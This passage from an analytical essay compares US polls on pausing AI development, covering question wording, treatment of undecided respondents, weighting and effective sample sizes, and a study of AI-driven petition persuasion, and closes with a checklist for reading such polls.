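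The last two rows of the table don't show that Trump's remarks split the public. The 22-point gap that Labow reports from late September is about the same size as the gap on regulation in the spring and summer, before Trump spoke. The questions also differ too much to show a trend. The party agreement in the first row, from Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), was itself new, because Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in earlier years. By September Republicans were less worried than Democrats, with 29% calling the risks very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

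Many Republicans had not adopted the president's position in the days after he announced it. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% were not sure. Just 18% put innovation ahead of safety. They may have heard his view and disagreed, or may not have heard it yet. If most hadn't, Republican support for a slowdown could still fall a long way.

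Voters also hadn't settled on which party to trust on AI. Democrats led on the issue by 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), but *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a *New York Times*/Siena poll that gave Republicans a small edge. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party. Cues from party leaders should have less influence on an issue where neither party has a clear advantage.

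*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that by the end of October, after six weeks of this argument, over half of voters still opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That fits the view that caution about AI is durable, although opposing superintelligence is not the same as supporting a pause.

YouGov's 2023 results are a poor guide to how question wording would affect answers now. A version that gives only arguments for a pause could now say that the heads of the leading laboratories want to slow down, and a balanced version could name the president and China instead of unnamed critics. Both arguments are probably stronger than the originals, and many more respondents have already heard them. A pollster could measure the effect of the new party cue by telling a random half of respondents Trump's position before asking about a pause.

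### Changing minds and getting people to act

A campaign also has to get its supporters to act, and the arguments that change minds may not be the ones that move people to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group talked with a model about something neutral. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website.

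The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The versions that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few versions. The first is compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship could still exist.

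In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it raised petition signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did.

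Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they paid participants for their attention, which a campaign can't easily do. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and none of the petitions was about AI. But Battiston and colleagues found a similar gap between changing people's views on AI and getting them to sign. A pause could therefore keep its majority in the polls and still be defeated by a smaller group of opponents who cared more. It could also become more likely despite losing some support, if its remaining supporters started to act.

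## How to read a published poll on an AI pause

In April 2023, two polls less than two weeks apart asked Americans about an AI pause after giving them an argument from each side. Support was 60% in the balanced arm of YouGov's poll and 51% in Rethink Priorities' poll. Depending on which poll they saw, readers would conclude that a comfortable majority or a bare one supported a pause. Several things could have caused the 9-point gap, and most can affect any poll on a pause.

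### Two balanced questions, 9 points apart

Elsey and Moss ran the Rethink Priorities poll on Prolific and paid people £0.75 to take a survey of about five minutes. Of the 2,523 adults who took part, 2,444 answered the questions and passed the attention checks. After a statistical adjustment to match the US population, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. In YouGov's balanced arm, 60% supported a pause, 20% opposed it and 20% were unsure.

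Only about 333 people answered YouGov's balanced version, so the 9-point gap has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, and weighting would widen that. Chance alone probably didn't produce the gap, but the real difference could be as small as 3 or 4 points.

The two polls attributed the arguments to different people. YouGov attributed the case for a pause to more than 1,000 technology leaders and the case against it to unnamed critics. Elsey and Moss attributed the first to "some" technology leaders and the second to "other technology leaders". They made these changes to reduce demand effects, and thought the more neutral wording might explain the lower support. The results are consistent with this, since opponents of equal standing should both lower support and raise opposition. But in YouGov's experiment, adding the critics' sentence lowered support by only 1 point, so the change in attribution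 would have to have a far larger effect than that to explain the difference between the polls.

Elsey and Moss also offered a neutral answer, while YouGov gave people without a view only "not sure". A common way to allow for this is to count only those who took a side. Support is then 51/(51 + 25) = 67% for Elsey and Moss and 60/(60 + 20) = 75% for YouGov, so the gap narrows only from 9 points to 8. (Elsey and Moss put opposition in YouGov's balanced arm at 21%, probably because of rounding, which would make the gap 7 points.)

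This step assumes that people in the middle would have split in the same proportions as everyone else. Other assumptions give other answers. Suppose a share m of the middle group would support a pause if they had to choose, and m is the same in both polls. The gap is then

(60 + 20m) − (51 + 24m) = 9 − 4m

The gap in support between the two polls is 9 points if everyone who neither supported nor opposed a pause would oppose one, and 5 points if they would all support one. It would nearly vanish if three-quarters of this middle group in Elsey and Moss's poll would support a pause but only half of YouGov's would, which would put support at 69% and 70%. That could happen if the neutral option in Elsey and Moss's poll attracted many weak supporters. However, a neutral option should draw people away from opposition too, and opposition was 5 points higher in that poll.

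The panel is a less likely explanation. Elsey and Moss set no quotas for different kinds of people, but they advertised the study only as "A survey about current attitudes", so it had no special appeal to people interested in AI. Their respondents were also more supportive of a federal AI agency than Monmouth's telephone sample, which would be surprising if Prolific attracted people who dislike restrictions on AI.

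When a poll doesn't use quotas, its result depends heavily on how it adjusts the responses. Elsey and Moss used multilevel regression and poststratification. This method estimates how opinion varies with traits such as age, sex, education, party and state. It then predicts support for each combination of traits and averages the predictions, weighted by each combination's share of the population.

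Suppose 45% of graduates and 55% of other people support a pause. A sample that is 60% graduates will show 49% support. If graduates make up only 35% of the public, adjusting for education alone changes the figure to 0.35 × 45 + 0.65 × 55 = 51.5%. In the real poll, men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, so a sample with too many men would have understated support without an adjustment.

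Elsey and Moss also tried a weighting method that accounted for how often people used the internet, and the results changed little. The choice of weighting method is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap. But neither method can correct for volunteers who differ from other people of the same age, education and party, and YouGov's panel has the same problem.

The date may have mattered too. YouGov finished on 11 April. Elsey and Moss date their poll to 14 April, but the version Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives 14 April in its summary and 21 April in its appendix, so the polls were 3 or 10 days apart. Opinion doesn't usually move far in that time, but support under YouGov's original wording had fallen 8 points in about a week that month.

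All these differences occurred together, so their effects can't be separated using the published figures. A pollster could isolate the effect of the wording by giving YouGov's balanced text to a random half of one sample and Elsey and Moss's text to the other half. Detecting a difference between 60% and 51% would take about 475 people in each half, or roughly the sample of one ordinary national poll.

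Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in both polls, whatever caused the gap between the polls. Describing the 51% as "most Americans" is riskier, because the true figure could be 49% given sampling error alone.

### Whether support had risen by 2025

Between 30 July and 4 August 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 US adults about a temporary pause and found 67% in favour and 16% against. That support is 16 points higher than the 51% Elsey and Moss found a little over two years earlier. Verasight's question was more favourable to a pause, which may explain some or all of the gap.

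Verasight's question told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause and mentioned no critics. This wording is mildly one-sided, with an endorsement but no explicit argument. Verasight also described a different policy from YouGov's six-month pause. Verasight's pause would cover systems that can "outperform humans at most tasks", which some people may take as a warning, and would last until stronger regulations were in place, which gives it a clear purpose.

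| Poll | Support | Oppose | No side | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, pro-only, April 2023 | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, balanced, April 2023 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 67% | 16% | 17% | 80% |

Among people who took a side, support rose 13 points from Elsey and Moss's poll to Verasight's, so Verasight's smaller middle group accounts for only about 3 points of the 16-point overall rise. YouGov's pro-only arm is a better baseline because, like Verasight's poll, it cited supporters and no critics. Support rose 6 points from that baseline, with a margin of error of about 6. It fell 2 points from YouGov's first poll, which used the same one-sided wording and found 69% support.

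A writer could report a large rise, a small rise or a slight fall in support for a pause, depending on which poll from the same month they chose as the starting point. A real rise is plausible, since Rethink Priorities found that people worried more about AI in 2025 than in 2023, but measuring it would require asking the same question in the same way both times.

Verasight's majority depends less than Elsey and Moss's on how one counts the undecided. If every unsure respondent in Verasight's poll had opposed a pause, supporters would still have led by 67% to 33%. If everyone in Elsey and Moss's middle group had opposed one, the result would have been 51% to 49%. Verasight's supporters were also fairly committed, with 36% of all respondents strongly in favour and 31% somewhat in favour. We can't tell how many would have stayed in favour after reading an argument against a pause.

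### Why "too fast" is not support for a pause

Labow reports that 64% of adults in the September 2026 AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that another 27% thought the pace was about right.

The 64% who said AI was developing too fast were judging only its current pace. They didn't have to choose a remedy or accept any drawbacks, so the figure doesn't measure support for a pause. About half of adults in the same poll thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, which means at least roughly one in seven held both views.

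Another poll from the same week, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did ask what companies should do. It gave people four options, and 30% wanted AI companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% wanted them to slow down. Even if everyone who chose to stop also thought AI was moving too fast, they would be fewer than half of the 64% who thought so in AP-NORC's poll.

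Quinnipiac found that 77% of respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, 13 points more than the share of AP-NORC's respondents who thought AI was developing too fast. Some people apparently want a slower pace as a precaution even though they don't think the current pace is too fast.

Combining respondents who want to slow AI development with those who want to stop it can mislead readers about support for a pause. A Bloomberg story, republished as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), reported that nearly eight in ten favoured slowing AI development or stopping it "altogether". The total is correct, but most of those people chose slowing. The option to stop applied only to powerful systems, and only until someone could evaluate their safety.

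The 30% is a limited measure of support for a pause because it counts only people who preferred a halt to three other options. Some of those who chose to slow down would probably support a pause if slowing down were not an option. The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions produced that kind of shift. CBS News had also found, a week or so earlier, that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

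In another Quinnipiac University Poll result, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. This is weak evidence of what people would give up for safety, because most respondents wanted development to slow down anyway. A question about losing ground to China would have been a harder test. Claims Journal reports that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least 46% wanted AI companies to slow down or stop and also wanted the United States to keep its lead. The poll doesn't show which they would put first.

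Questions about pace can also differ. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, but someone could be surprised by AI's speed and still be pleased with it.

### When leaving out the undecided misleads

Leaving out people without an opinion hardly changed the gap between the two 2023 polls, but it makes a large difference to the polls on the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% too slow, and 16% were not sure. The 63% is almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September.

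Leaving out the people who were not sure raises Pew's figure to 75% but AP-NORC's only to 65%, because almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three answers about pace. This widens the gap between the two polls from no more than a point to 10 points.

One possible reason is that many of Pew's unsure respondents would have called the pace about right or too slow if forced to choose. In that case, leaving them out exaggerates the share of people who think AI is moving too fast. Opinion may also have changed between February and September. It is safest to report the share of all respondents first and use the share among those who took a side only as a check.

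### Sample size, margins and sponsors

Readers can estimate how much precision a poll lost to weighting from its published margin of error. For a simple random sample, the largest margin is m = 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of respondents. Turning the formula round gives the effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample with the same margin:

n = 0.96/m²

Here m is a proportion, so a margin of 3 points is 0.03.

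| Poll | Respondents | Published margin | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025 | 1,509 | 3.1 points | About 1,000 |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 points | About 2,000 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 1,202 | 3.5 points | About 780 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | 2.9 points | About 1,140 |

AP-NORC interviewed about 940 more people than Quinnipiac, but weighting reduced its lead in effective sample size to about 360. Another strength of the AP-NORC poll is that NORC recruits its panel by random sampling.

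*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's report on a survey for the Future of Life Institute, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause and gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. That is the margin for a simple random sample of 2,000, but the firm weighted its results, so the true margin is almost certainly wider. The firm also describes its respondents as "randomly selected", but it recruited them by text message and from a panel, and people drawn at random from a volunteer panel would still all be volunteers.

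The institute also published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it has a stake in the result. That is a good reason to read its questions closely, but it doesn't make the answers false. Verasight and Rethink Priorities each paid for their own polls. Elsey and Moss hoped their findings would inform advocacy on AI risk, but warned that more extreme positions might have "little mass appeal".

### A list of checks

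1. Read the exact question and all the answer options. Note which AI systems the pause covers, how long it lasts and who would impose it.
2. See whose arguments respondents read first. Check whether both sides appear, and whether their messengers sound equally credible.
3. Look for the alternative to a pause. If the question names none, different respondents may have had different alternatives in mind.
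4. Find out how many people took no side, and whether they could choose a neutral answer. Recalculate the result with all of them opposed to see whether the majority depends on them.
5. Look at the earlier questions. A series about extinction or lost jobs may change how people think about a pause.
6. Check how the pollster found respondents, when it interviewed them, how it weighted the answers and who paid.
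7. Check whether the pollster randomly assigned people to different wordings. Without that, a difference from another poll could come from any of the items above.
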